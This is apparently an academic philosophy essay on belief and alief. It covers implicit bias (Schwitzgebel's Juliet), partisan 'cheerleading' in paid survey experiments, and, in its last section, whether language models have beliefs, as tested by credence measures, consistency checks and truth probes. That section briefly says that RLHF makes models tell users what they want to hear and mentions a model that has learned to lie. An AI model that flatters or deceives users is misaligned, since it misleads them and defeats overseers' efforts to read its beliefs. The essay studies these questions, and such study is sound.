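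Doubt about the contents is unlikely to explain their reluctance. A label is normally evidence of what a bottle contains because the person who wrote it knew what was inside. These participants knew that their label was no evidence, since they could just as easily have stuck it on the other bottle.

In 1990, Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Bonnie Ross tested a label that said the sugar was not poison, in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*. An experimenter poured sugar from one container into two bottles. One label said "sucrose, table sugar" and the other said "not sodium cyanide, not poison", followed by another "not" and a red skull and crossbones. Participants again chose which bottle got which label. The experimenter then added sugar from each bottle to a separate cup of unsweetened red drink. Participants were still reluctant to drink from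 the cup with the "not poison" sugar, though less so than when the label had said that the sugar was poison.

The participants had seen where the sugar came from, so they had little reason to be suspicious of the label, as they might be in ordinary life, where people seldom write labels denying the presence of poison. A participant who believed the label should have found it reassuring. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off an alief, and that the "not" in front of it did little to prevent this. Mandelbaum's theory offers another explanation, which is that a person has to think of cyanide to understand "not sodium cyanide" and may briefly believe that it is there.

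Some people who avoid such a drink say they know it's silly, while others might say there is bad magic in it. *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?* points out that both groups behave the same way, and suggests that both are interpreting a choice they have already made. If so, avoiding the cup is poor evidence that someone believes in magic. Avoiding it also takes little effort when there is another cup on the table, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the reluctance is.

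### Juliet and her students

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and found the case for equality compelling. She defends it sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term some students look brighter to her than others, and the black students never do. A clever comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, although her black students make clever comments just as often. This affects her marking and how she leads discussions. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know this about herself and try to make up for it, but she can't watch herself constantly, and her efforts sometimes come across as condescension.

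Juliet is an invented and rather extreme example of implicit bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) uses this term for relatively unconscious and automatic features of prejudiced judgement and behaviour. Psychologists often measure it by timing how quickly people sort faces and words into pairs. Someone may be faster at grouping dark-skinned faces with negative words than with positive ones. Juliet would presumably get this result, but many people whose daily conduct is much less biased than hers get it too.

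Philosophers who disagree about such people have mostly used their own examples, so applying their views to Juliet takes some extrapolation. Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler would say that she believes in racial equality, because they think belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Juliet formed her view by weighing the research, but her reactions persist in spite of it, so they must come from habit, association or alief. Zimmerman also appeals to the way we criticise people. If a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, nobody calls him ignorant or tries to persuade him that it has moved. Similarly, a lecture on racial equality would be wasted on Juliet because she already knows the arguments. Schwitzgebel replies that some of our criticism of people with racist beliefs does apply to her. We can say that her assumptions are biased,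 and the right argument at the right moment might stop her from marking an essay down.

David Hunter thinks people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they judge to be false. He defines belief much as Stalnaker does, by how a person is disposed to act and react. Juliet spends far more time dealing with students than reflecting on race, and with them she mostly acts as if black people were less intelligent. On this view she believes they are, although she rejects the belief, much as a smoker might reject his desire for a cigarette. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* reaches a similar conclusion about Jo, who says she does not think black people are untrustworthy but treats them as if they were. It argues that what we call conscious thoughts may be only images, such as the sound of inner speech, and that all beliefs are unconscious. If so, Jo has no conscious belief that could override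 her prejudice.

It would sound very strange if Juliet said, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but they aren't." But as with Moore's paradox, a sentence may be odd to say and still be true. Schwitzgebel objects more convincingly that Hunter's verdict leaves out how Juliet reasons about the question. By rejecting the racist claim and arguing against it, she already fails in one important way to act as if it were true.

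Others would say that Juliet has both beliefs. Brie Gertler seems to hold this view of similar cases, and Mandelbaum's account of implicit bias supports it. He argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs structured like sentences. On this account, a mind can store two contradictory sentences, and each may affect different behaviour. Schwitzgebel objects that saying without qualification that Juliet believes both things is as confusing as calling a computer both reliable and unreliable. He adds that a representation somewhere in the mind isn't enough for belief, since the early stages of vision also contain representations that nobody believes.

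Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is in between believing in racial equality and failing to believe in it, because she has only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. He compares her to a computer that runs well except after a print job. He can call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on it during a flight, but not if a friend needs to print her dissertation. Likewise, someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in racial equality, while a black student warning another about her class can say that she doesn't. A careful description would explain how she reacts in different situations instead of saying whether she has the belief.

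Being in between is different from being unsure. Juliet has no doubts when she argues for equality, so a credence of 0.5 would misdescribe her. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in such cases a person's credence changes with the context, so Juliet's might be high in a debate and low in the classroom. But it is unclear what her credence would be when she is mowing the lawn. She can also show both attitudes at once, for example by giving too low a mark to a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

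Mandelbaum and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything Juliet does and still disagree about what she believes. A representationalist might say that she has two conflicting representations in her head and believes both. A dispositionalist can't say she believes both, because nobody can closely resemble both the typical believer in equality and the typical believer in inequality.

Schwitzgebel thinks that a person who trembles on a glass floor still fully believes that the floor is solid, because her trembling is a narrow exception with an obvious excuse. He contrasts her with an imaginary Stoic who argues that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield, mourns his friends for their own sake and takes care to stay alive. The Stoic's reactions depart from his philosophy much more widely. Albahari (2014) goes further and argues that no single analysis fits every such case. She accepts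 that aliefs exist but thinks that they explain less than Gendler claims.

### Evidence and inference

A more general way to settle these cases would be to ask whether the reactions respond to evidence. Helton notes in *The Revisability View of Belief* that many philosophers think a state must respond to evidence in some way to be a belief. Gendler argues that aliefs don't respond to evidence. The visitor could read the engineers' report and tremble just as much, but crossing the walkway every day might gradually cure her. Unlike Alston's reader, she could plan the change openly, because she wouldn't have to forget why she was doing it.

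Schwitzgebel thinks that Gendler exaggerates the difference between how automatic reactions and stated beliefs respond to evidence. When he starts parking in a new place, he soon turns the right way on leaving his office without thinking about it. A person who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" rather than "lots of love" reacts differently to messages, sometimes immediately. And what people say doesn't always follow the evidence. Juliet's belief in equality is part of her politics, and he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give it up if the evidence turned against it.

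The evidence is mixed on whether long exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign reduced implicit racial prejudice. Schwitzgebel cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported a large fall. But Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek (2010) found almost no change over the same period in a much larger collection of online tests. Even a real fall could have come from repeatedly seeing an admired black man on television, which would change an association as well as a belief.

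Inference may be a better test. Suppose you dislike Tom, and you learn that Tom dislikes Anna. If your attitude to Anna were only an association, it should get worse, because you now link her with someone unpleasant and with an act of dislike. But in an experiment by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2005), people who already disliked someone tended to favour those he disliked, even on an indirect measure. Mandelbaum takes such results as evidence that implicit attitudes can combine in something like an inference, in this case that the enemy of my enemy is my friend.

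*Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* accepts that Mandelbaum has shown implicit attitudes to be more than associations, but denies that they are beliefs. Beliefs can combine with almost any of a person's other beliefs to produce new ones, which Stich called "inferential promiscuity". Implicit attitudes enter into only some inferences. People's ordinary beliefs don't combine perfectly either, so it is a matter of judgement how freely an attitude must combine with a person's beliefs to count as a belief itself.

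Imagining a change in what a person wants can help us judge how much a state resembles a belief. If one of Rozin's participants needed to poison a rat, she would surely not reach for the sugar labelled "cyanide", although she would if she believed it was poison. The label only makes her avoid the bottle. Suppose that Juliet must choose a student as her partner in a philosophy quiz, and later an opponent whom she would like to beat. If her expectations are as Schwitzgebel describes, she will tend to pass over black students as partners and favour them as opponents. Her expectation guides her choice under either desire, as a belief would, although she never concludes from it that the research on intelligence is wrong. It is therefore much more like a belief than the reluctance to drink from the cup.

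### Should the whole pattern decide?

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) gives a practical argument for letting a person's whole pattern of conduct, feeling and thought determine what she believes. He imagines Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors. Daniel tips generously and argues about this with his uncle. But he steps aside in corridors for well-dressed people, and when he tells a man clearing tables that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, both of them notice that something sounds wrong.

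Schwitzgebel starts from the claim that the facts don't force us to say either that Daniel believes in equal respect or that he doesn't, so we can ask which use of the word "belief" would serve us better. He thinks such a central word should refer to whatever matters most, and that how people live matters more than what they would endorse on reflection, which he suggests calling "judgement". He also thinks this usage makes it harder for people to flatter themselves. To find out whether he believes in equal respect, Daniel would have to notice how he treats waiters as well as ask himself whether he endorses it.

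This might only make Daniel defensive. Schwitzgebel says that research on confronting people about prejudice doesn't yet show whether a gentle or a blunt approach works better, and that he would decline to give a simple answer rather than tell Daniel flatly that he doesn't believe what he says. He accepts that "it's complicated" would mislead someone who asks Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve respect, since they usually want to know where he stands. Gendler's approach could avoid this problem by keeping "belief" for what Daniel endorses and using "alief" to draw attention to the rest. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to that in principle, but he guesses that philosophers would take conduct more seriously if it were part of belief.

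Representationalists can reply that this mistakes the effects of belief for belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the issue as whether acting as if something were true is what believing it consists in, or only an outward sign of belief. Putnam made a similar point about polio and its symptoms. Two people could behave just like Juliet for different reasons, one because she has two conflicting beliefs and the other because she has one belief and some stubborn associations. Arguments might help the first, while the second might need a lot of practice. Choosing a useful meaning for "belief" won't tell us which explanation fits Juliet.

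A dispositionalist can answer with an example from the same encyclopedia, in which an alien named Rudolfo settles in America and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. We would naturally say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we had no idea what was inside his head. This shows that we use behaviour to attribute beliefs, but a representationalist can reply that we are assuming something inside him explains his behaviour. Schwitzgebel's practical argument is strongest as advice about how to describe people like Daniel. It applies only where the facts leave the question open, and a representationalist thinks research on the mind could settle it.

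### Steering by more than one map

Schwitzgebel borrows Ramsey's comparison of belief to a map, and points out that people act on what they take for granted as well as on what they say. But a single map can't easily show a mountain both north and south of a river. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who thinks beliefs are like maps must allow that a person with inconsistent beliefs has several maps, and must explain how they fit together.

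One map is probably enough for the visitor on the walkway. The state that makes her tremble indicates a drop, and there is one. Whether that state is mistaken depends on its function, as it did for Dretske's bacteria. It is correct if its function is to indicate a drop, but mistaken if its function is to indicate a danger of falling, because the glass will hold her. In either case it controls only some feelings and a few movements. Her information that the glass is solid guides where she walks and what she tells her friends. An account of belief as the information that guides conduct therefore supports Gendler's verdict that she believes the walkway is safe.

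The same account doesn't clearly settle what Juliet believes. She wants to mark fairly, and the marks she gives would be fair if her black students wrote worse essays than they do. Her marking therefore fits the racist belief under Stalnaker's definition. She also wants to tell the truth, and what she says in debates would be true only if the races were equally intelligent. The definition doesn't specify how much of her conduct has to fit a belief before she counts as having it. Gendler objects more fundamentally that definitions like this treat everything a person does as the product of belief and desire.

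Juliet's expectations also raise a question for Dretske, who thought that a state comes to guide behaviour because of what it indicates. Her black students do as well as the others, so her sense of who looks bright doesn't indicate who is bright. She may have picked it up from films, or from people whose approval depended on whether she shared their assumptions, not on how bright anyone was.

If her university offered her a bonus for accurate marking, she could cover the names on the essays before reading them. Her marks would become fairer, but she might still be surprised each time she uncovered a black student's name on a very good essay.

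## Survey answers before and after payment for accuracy

Political scientists have paid Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics, a test similar to Juliet's imaginary bonus for accurate marking. If someone's answer changes when money depends on it, they may not have believed the answer they gave without payment.

When people aren't paid for accuracy, their answers to factual questions can differ widely by party. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, describe a national survey from 1988, at the end of the Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency, which asked how unemployment had changed since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. Over 80 per cent of strong Republicans said that it had got better, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. In 1996, with the Democrat Bill Clinton in office, the budget deficit had shrunk dramatically,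 and 39 per cent of Democrats said so, compared with 25 per cent of Republicans.

Many scholars concluded that opposing partisans hold different beliefs about the facts. Others suspected "expressive responding", in which people give survey answers that are more partisan than what they believe about the facts.

### A dollar or two for each correct answer

Prior and colleagues ran two nationally representative online surveys, one of 618 people shortly before the 2004 presidential election and one of 1,511 people in spring 2008. Each survey had questions about five economic facts, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. A time limit on each question made it hard to look up the answers. The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, $1 for each correct answer in 2004 or $2 in 2008.

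George W. Bush, a Republican, was president in both years, so overstating economic problems suited Democrats and understating them suited Republicans. The researchers called errors that suited a person's own party "congenial" and measured bias as

bias = percentage of congenial errors − percentage of uncongenial errors.

Without payment, 39.6 per cent of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1 per cent were uncongenial ones, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points, a fall of nearly half, but the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from almost zero to about 10 points.

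Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found much the same with different questions and participants. They ran one experiment within a large election survey of volunteers in 2008 and another in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They scored each answer from most Republican to most Democratic and compared the two parties' averages. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap by slightly more than half. The researchers left out questions that showed no gap without payment, which is one reason their figure is not strictly comparable with that of Prior and colleagues.

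### How payment could change a report but not a belief

Bullock and colleagues attributed their results to "partisan cheerleading". They proposed that people enjoy giving answers that favour their party, but can lose money by doing so when they are paid for accuracy. A simple model shows how this could work.

Suppose a Republican has to say how likely it is that some claim is true. Her credence is *p*, and she reports a number *r* between 0 and 1. She then earns

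*k*(1 − (*x* − *r*)²)

dollars, where *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and *k* sets the size of the payment. Her expected payment works out as

*k*(1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²).

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p*, so any other report lowers her expected payment. A scheme like this, under which reporting one's true credence maximises expected payment, is called a proper scoring rule. Squaring the error matters because if the scheme instead deducted money in proportion to the distance between *x* and *r*, someone with a credence of 0.3 would do best to report 0.

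Now suppose the claim flatters her party, and that reporting *r* gives her satisfaction worth *b* × *r* dollars. Her total is highest when

*r* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If *p* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.6, she reports 0.6 when *k* = 1 and 0.4 when *k* = 3. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.3 gives her an extra 18 cents' worth of satisfaction. This costs her 9 cents in expected payment when *k* = 1, but 27 cents when *k* = 3. Her credence is 0.3 throughout.

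A Democrat with the same credence, who dislikes the claim as much as she likes it, would report 0 when *k* = 1 and 0.2 when *k* = 3. The gap between their reports shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, although they agreed about the facts all along. If their credences differed, the gap would be

(*p*ᴿ − *p*ᴰ) + *b*/*k*,

where *p*ᴿ is the Republican's credence and *p*ᴰ the Democrat's. Payment reduces only the second part, and no finite payment removes it completely. On this model, then, some of the gap that remains when people are earning a dollar or two may still be cheering.

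Besides enjoyment, professing a falsehood might bring a person better standing with her own side and a chance to sway other people, according to Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*.

### Paying for "don't know"

The 2015 studies paid people for picking or writing the right answer and did not ask for their credences. Such a payment has little effect on someone who has no idea what the answer is. If a question has four options that seem equally likely to her and the prize is a dollar, each option is worth 25 cents to her. If one of them also gives her 2 cents' worth of partisan satisfaction, she will choose it, and she would still choose it if the prize were $100. But if the researchers also offer 33 cents for "don't know", choosing the partisan answer will cost her 6 cents, and she will probably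 admit that she doesn't know.

In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap between the parties shrank more than when they paid only for correct answers. They concluded that Americans know little about politics but often realise this. If so, much of the gap in ordinary surveys comes from people who don't know the right answer and guess in their party's favour, without firmly believing what they say.

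The payment may also hide some beliefs. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in one option would take the 33 cents too, even though she leans towards that option. So a smaller gap between the parties' answers when people can earn money by saying "don't know" does not prove that their credences are as close as their answers.

Prior and colleagues offered no "don't know" option. They found that encouraging accuracy made no difference to people with little general knowledge of politics, as one would expect if those people were guessing. Encouragement reduced bias among the knowledgeable, whose unpaid answers were the most biased. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that well-informed partisans seemed so wrong about the economy. The results suggest that such people often have less-partisan information but don't use it unless they have a reason to be accurate.

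### Two photographs of a crowd

Someone who gives the wrong unemployment rate may know the right one, but this is hard to prove. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, looked for a question that nobody could honestly get wrong. Donald Trump had claimed that the crowd at his inauguration in January 2017 was larger than Barack Obama's in 2009. Photographs taken from almost the same angle showed the Mall in Washington nearly full for Obama and with large empty spaces for Trump.

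IFLScience's *Trump Supporters And The Emperor's New Crowd Size* describes how the researchers showed 1,388 Americans both pictures, labelled only "A" and "B", two or three days after Trump's inauguration. They asked half of the participants which picture came from which inauguration, which people could honestly get wrong. They asked the others which picture had more people in it. According to Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, one in seven Trump supporters chose the emptier picture. About 4 per cent of Democrats did too, presumably through carelessness.

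In PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024), Ross and Levy report repeating the experiment several years after the argument about the crowds began. They again found more wrong answers among Republicans than among Democrats, but the effect was smaller than in 2017.

This is the best evidence that some people knowingly give false answers to support their side, because the truth was on the screen. But six in seven Trump supporters gave the right answer without any payment. Some may not have recognised the pictures, so they had no partisan reason to answer falsely. Others probably did recognise them and still answered honestly. In the scoring-rule model, an unpaid person who gets any satisfaction from a false report should report 1, so the model must be leaving something out. People seem to dislike saying what is plainly false, even when no payment is at stake. If so, *k* should stand for everything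 that makes a person care about accuracy, including money.

It is hard to infer from the photographs how often people cheer on other questions. Cheering might be more common where the truth is less obvious, because a false answer about a picture is more embarrassing than a wrong guess about the national debt. But more people can also honestly get those less obvious questions wrong.

### What else could explain the change

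In 2008 Prior and colleagues gave a third group no money, but told them that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was really important to answer accurately. Bias was 3.4 points in this group, compared with 3.8 points among people offered $2 for each correct answer and 9.9 points among people who received neither the money nor the appeal.

The appeal hardly changed the share of correct answers, which was 33.2 per cent without it and 33.5 per cent with it. If people had been concealing the right answers, the share should have risen more. Congenial errors became less common, but uncongenial ones rose from 28.4 to 31.6 per cent, which suggests that people were guessing differently rather than admitting what they knew. Payment had a somewhat larger effect, raising the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points over the two surveys.

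Prior and colleagues had allowed for this with the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because a Republican is president. If she cares more about being accurate, she may distrust this shortcut and look for other clues, or even overcorrect and guess too low. Both answers are sincere, though she reasoned more carefully about the second.

Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, point out that political scientists widely think people construct many survey answers on the spot, which makes it doubtful that they had the relevant beliefs before anyone asked. Someone with a vague sense that things are going badly might have no credence about whether the unemployment rate is above 6 per cent. To answer, she has to produce something more definite than anything she had in mind, like Dennett's diner ordering beans.

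The worked example could therefore have another explanation. Suppose a second Republican, like the first, reports 0.6 when *k* = 1 and 0.4 when *k* = 3, but gets no satisfaction from cheering. Her first impression gave her a credence of 0.6, and the bigger prize lowered it to 0.4, but only by making her think longer, much as a bonus got people to count dots in the experiments on wishful thinking. A researcher could not tell the two Republicans apart from these two reports alone. A third payment would help a little, since the cheering model predicts a report of 0.35 when *k* = 6, while the other explanation makes no exact prediction.

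Payment may also lead people to guess what the researcher counts as correct. Suppose a man thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures. He has a credence of 0.8 that unemployment is above 10 per cent, but only 0.1 that the researcher will mark this claim as true. Under the scoring rule he expects to earn most by reporting 0.1, which is further from his belief than the answer he would have given without payment.

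Researchers can reduce this problem by asking what the official figure is, because people can answer that honestly even if they don't trust the figure. The appeal used in 2008 did not clearly avoid the problem. In it, the researchers first said that the government gathers many economic statistics and that they wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. Someone who distrusted those statistics could have taken this as a request to repeat them.

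A partisan answer may still reflect what the person thinks. Prior and colleagues say that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions. A Democrat in 2008 might sincerely have held the opinion, in Dennett's sense, that Bush had managed the economy badly, and expressed it by giving a gloomy figure for unemployment. Similarly, a diner who had terrible food and excellent service might call the service terrible because nobody has asked about the food. For half of the participants in 2008, the questions mentioned Bush by name. Money and appeals for accuracy had about half as much effect on these participants as on the rest, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

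### How much of the gap is insincere

In *Partisan Expressive Responding*, Graham (2026) reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 questions. Without treatment, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 19 per cent of the answer scale. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding reduced it to about 14 per cent, a fall of roughly a quarter. Payment for correct answers reduced bias by about a third, more than the average treatment but less than in the two studies from 2015.

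The parties also agreed more than the size of the gap might suggest. Questions that got high answers from Democrats mostly got high answers from Republicans too. Across the questions, the correlation between the two parties' average answers was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it.

Graham's results count against a simple version of the cheering explanation. Strong partisans should enjoy cheering more than people who only lean towards a party, so payment and other treatments should affect them more. But the treatments reduced the gap by 21 per cent among strong partisans, 27 per cent among weak ones and 17 per cent among leaners, and these differences could be due to chance. People with more education did not respond more strongly either. The theory that people make quick inferences in their party's favour also predicts stronger responses among strong partisans and more educated people,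 so the results count against it too.

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let people look for information before they answered, and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment reduced the partisan gap only modestly, and it had no effect on partisan differences in which sources people chose. This is good evidence of sincerity, because someone who wanted the money and privately thought her party's favourite news outlets were unreliable would have had good reason to look elsewhere. In a July 2020 follow-up, they asked about Covid-19, and the partisan gap barely changed when wrong answers cost people money.

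Peterson acknowledged in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) that on some topics the consequences of being wrong might be serious enough to shrink the gap further. The scoring-rule model also allows for this, because a small *k* leaves some cheering in the answers. But under the model, even a modest payment should noticeably reduce a gap made up mostly of cheering, so the Covid-19 result is hard to explain as cheering.

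*Expressive Survey Responding*, a review by Malka and Adelman, concludes that evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters is limited. Some commentators had called expressive responding good for democracy, since people who only pretend to believe something false can still act on what they know. If Malka and Adelman are right, fewer people are pretending than the early experiments suggested. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports Graham's finding that the gap between the parties in views of the economy after the 2024 election may reflect sincere differences in judgement. But earlier studies had found some of the clearest signs of expressive responding in answers about the economy, so a finding from one period may not hold in another.

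Records of what people have done can sometimes show whether a survey answer is accurate. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Enrijeta Shino, Daniel Smith and Laura Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable proportion of the Republicans who usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. A few may have misremembered, but someone who had voted by post in every recent election is unlikely to make that mistake.

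Partisans' behaviour can also support what they say. Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber found that after an election, supporters of the winning party become more optimistic about the economy and say they intend to spend more. Consumption then rises in areas where many of them live. People seldom spend their own money just to show support for a president, so this suggests that the optimism is sincere. But the optimism is about the future, and people who disagree about economic policy can reasonably have different expectations. It doesn't show that partisans sincerely disagree about last year's unemployment rate.

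Paying people for accurate answers reveals little about whether they believe that Trump's opponents stole the 2020 election, because those who believe it would expect a researcher to mark the claim false. Graham and Yair (2023) checked, among other things, whether people gave the same answer over time. People who were confident that there had been fraud tended to remain confident, whereas those confident in Trump's earlier claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016 did not. Others suspected that the 2020 claim was true without fully accepting it. Graham and Yair concluded that people believed this claim more genuinely than other political falsehoods that researchers have measured.

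A respondent who gives the same answer year after year probably didn't make it up for the survey, but she may endorse the opinion without relying on it. Her plans for the next election would be better evidence of what she believes. If she thinks officials will again throw out honest votes, she has less reason to queue for an hour to vote, unless she also thinks a large enough turnout could defeat the fraud.

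## Language models trained by reward and by documents

Paying people a dollar for each correct answer can change their answers by giving them an incentive. Reward also changes the answers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it does so through reinforcement, which alters the model itself. It might therefore change whatever the model has in place of beliefs, as well as its answers.

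*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model the beginnings of passages from an enormous collection of text. The model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and training then adjusts the model's internal connections to raise the probability of the word that did come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to the same question, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, the same effect that the host's delight had on his guest's weather forecasts.

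### Truth as the standard for a model's states

A language model could hold information without believing any of it, as a dictionary does. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of them are beliefs. Their test is whether truth is the standard of correctness for a state, as it is for beliefs but not for imaginings.

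On this test, a model has no beliefs after pre-training alone, because its states are only supposed to help it predict text. Suppose people on the internet often repeat the myth that Napoleon was unusually short. A state that represents him as short will help the model predict what people write about him, so the state serves its purpose even though it is false.

Further training can supply the missing standard. If raters reward truthful answers, training will favour internal states that help to produce them, and truth may become the purpose of those states. This resembles Dretske's account of how reward recruits an indicator. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or pre-training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect.

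Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they take to be true. This raises the same problem as Dretske's magnetic bacteria, because a state's function could be to represent either what is true or what raters will accept. Raters may also prefer an answer because it is friendly or encouraging. Whether RLHF gives a model beliefs in this sense therefore depends on what the raters reward. Hofweber and colleagues conclude too quickly that RLHF generally trains models for truthfulness.

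Hofweber and colleagues' view of pre-training is also open to question. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply to critics who say that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts words. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, whether or not they believe the truth, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do. Hofweber and colleagues can accept all this and still say that prediction, not truth, is the standard for the model's states. But they would then need to explain how truth became the standard for human beliefs, given that natural selection favoured leaving descendants.

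They also propose a way to measure a model's credence. Ask the model whether *p* is the case, and add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, and then to all the ways of saying no. Its credence in *p* is

yes / (yes + no).

If the forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.6, the forms of "no" have 0.15, and the rest goes to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this", the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8. The definition doesn't require a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1, so a model that has learned from contradictory text might have a credence above 0.5 in both.

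This method assumes that the model says what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues call the result "revealed belief" and say the method would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

### Getting the same answer in different words

A belief should stay the same when its wording changes, since "It will rain" and "Es wird regnen" express the same proposition. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, applied this test to small models with about 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Many later models have over a thousand times as many. Hase and colleagues followed Dennett in treating belief as a state that carries information and is separate from any desire, and they expected beliefs to be at least somewhat consistent.

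The models were asked, for example, which team the basketball player Ali Kanaan plays for, and then which team he is associated with. On one set of questions, they gave the same answer to both versions 69.5 per cent of the time. On another set, where the models had to complete facts about people, the figure was 25.8 per cent. On the first set, the answers matched 92 per cent of the time when the original answer was correct and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

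The models did better at drawing some conclusions. When a model correctly accepted a claim such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it was also right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6 per cent of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this kind of rule only 16.5 per cent of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

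A model that accepts a claim in one wording and rejects it in another seems to have learned something about a particular sentence. This resembles an opinion more than a belief, although an opinion in Dennett's sense also requires the thinker to endorse the sentence. Inconsistency is stronger evidence against belief than consistency is for it, because a careful liar would be consistent too. A strict requirement of consistency for belief would also exclude people like Juliet, the professor whose reactions contradict what she says about race.

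### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe. This is a small, separate program that receives part of the model's internal activity while the model processes a statement, and predicts from it whether the statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that reveals whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

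Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements that people had labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and tested them on statements about a different subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this with Meta's model LLaMA 30b, the probes were right between 69 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and on which part of the model they read. But five out of six probes did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Also training the probes on some negated statements raised their accuracy to between 53 and 63 per cent.

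The original probes had apparently learned to detect something that only coincided with truth in the training examples, such as whether a sentence was true and contained no "not". Similarly, a program that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann expect more varied examples to produce better probes. However, researchers can train probes only on statements they are sure are true or false. On those statements, a probe could do just as well by detecting what textbooks say or what most people believe instead of truth.

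Collin Burns and colleagues had designed a probe that needs no labels. It receives a sentence and its negation, and gives them the scores *a* and *b*. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *a* − *b*)² + (the smaller of *a* and *b*)².

The first part pushes the two scores to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second part keeps the probe from scoring everything 0.5. But a probe that always gives 1 to the sentence without "not" and 0 to the one with it gets the best possible result, zero, whatever the sentences are about. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes usually did something like this and were between 50 and 57 per cent accurate.

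Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but he doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own. So a probe reveals a belief only if the model uses the information the probe extracts. Their 2024 paper lists four conditions that a belief-like state should meet to some degree. It should be accurate and coherent, work in the same way across different subjects, and affect the model's output. Researchers can test the last condition by altering the internal activity and checking whether the output changes, which is much harder to do with a person.

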